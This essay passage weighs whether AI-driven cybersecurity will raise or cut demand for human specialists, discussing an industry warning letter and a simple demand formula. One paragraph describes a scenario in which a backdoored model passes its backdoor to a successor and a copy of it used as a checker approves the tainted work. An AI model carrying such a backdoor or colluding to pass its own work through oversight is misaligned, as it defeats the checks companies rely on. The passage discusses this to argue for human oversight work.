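Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on 27 August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, opens with the claim that there is "a limited window" to strengthen defences. Several of the companies sell the AI tools they urge defenders to use, so they have an obvious interest in giving this warning, but the evidence from Mythos also supports it.

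One can read the letter as a forecast that the world will need fewer specialists. Its signatories say that AI gives more defenders access to specialist skills and makes basic security tasks faster, cheaper and better. They recommend using cheaper models for routine searches and saving the best models for the hardest problems. A water company that could never afford an expert in finding security flaws could pay to use a model with much of the expert's ability.

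The rest of the letter supports the opposite reading. The signatories say that security teams, particularly those protecting critical infrastructure, have historically lacked resources, and ask governments and AI companies to give them hands-on support. After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to check that the fix works and that installing it won't shut down a hospital. Engineers can't patch some systems without disrupting an essential service, so they must protect those systems another way and test that too. 80,000 Hours likewise concludes that as AI makes attacks easier, the world needs more skilled defenders.

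Which effect is larger depends on two numbers:

specialists needed, relative to today = (growth in the number of flaws to deal with) × (share of the work on each flaw that AI can't do)

If AI takes over 60% of the work on each flaw but finds five times as many flaws, employers need 5 × 0.4 = 2 times as many specialists. If the number of flaws rises by only half, they need 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times as many. The number of flaws found may well jump for a few years, while AI works through decades of old software, and then fall. The share of the work left for people will probably keep shrinking. So demand for specialists could rise sharply and then collapse, which would suit people who are already trained much better than people who are about to start.

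But this evidence is mostly about ordinary software. The letter is mainly about hospitals, water treatment plants and the internet's infrastructure, which belong to the part of security that Chaver found relatively well staffed and expected to attract more government money. The letter is weaker evidence about her five problems, two of which could grow because of AI. The more research an AI company gives to its models, the more it needs people who can design checks on models they don't trust. In one scenario in *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a model with a hidden backdoor does most of a company's research and passes the backdoor on to its successor. The company couldn't simply leave the checks to another copy of that model, because the copy would have the same backdoor and might approve the work.

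AI will still change what a specialist does on these problems. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* suggests projects such as writing a plan for responding to a rogue deployment and listing which parts of a company's systems most need mathematical proof that they are secure. A current model could draft either quickly. A beginner who would have spent three months on the draft now adds much less, while someone who can spot what is missing from it adds at least as much as before. Similarly, AI can help prove that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should forbid.

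There is less evidence about chip specialists. AI can already help with much of the desk work, such as comparing customs records or estimating how many chips a factory produces. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software may not be able to open a sealed chip without leaving a trace, and an inspector still has to go to the data centre. Rival governments may also insist on human experts for some time, because each would wonder who had trained the other's AI.
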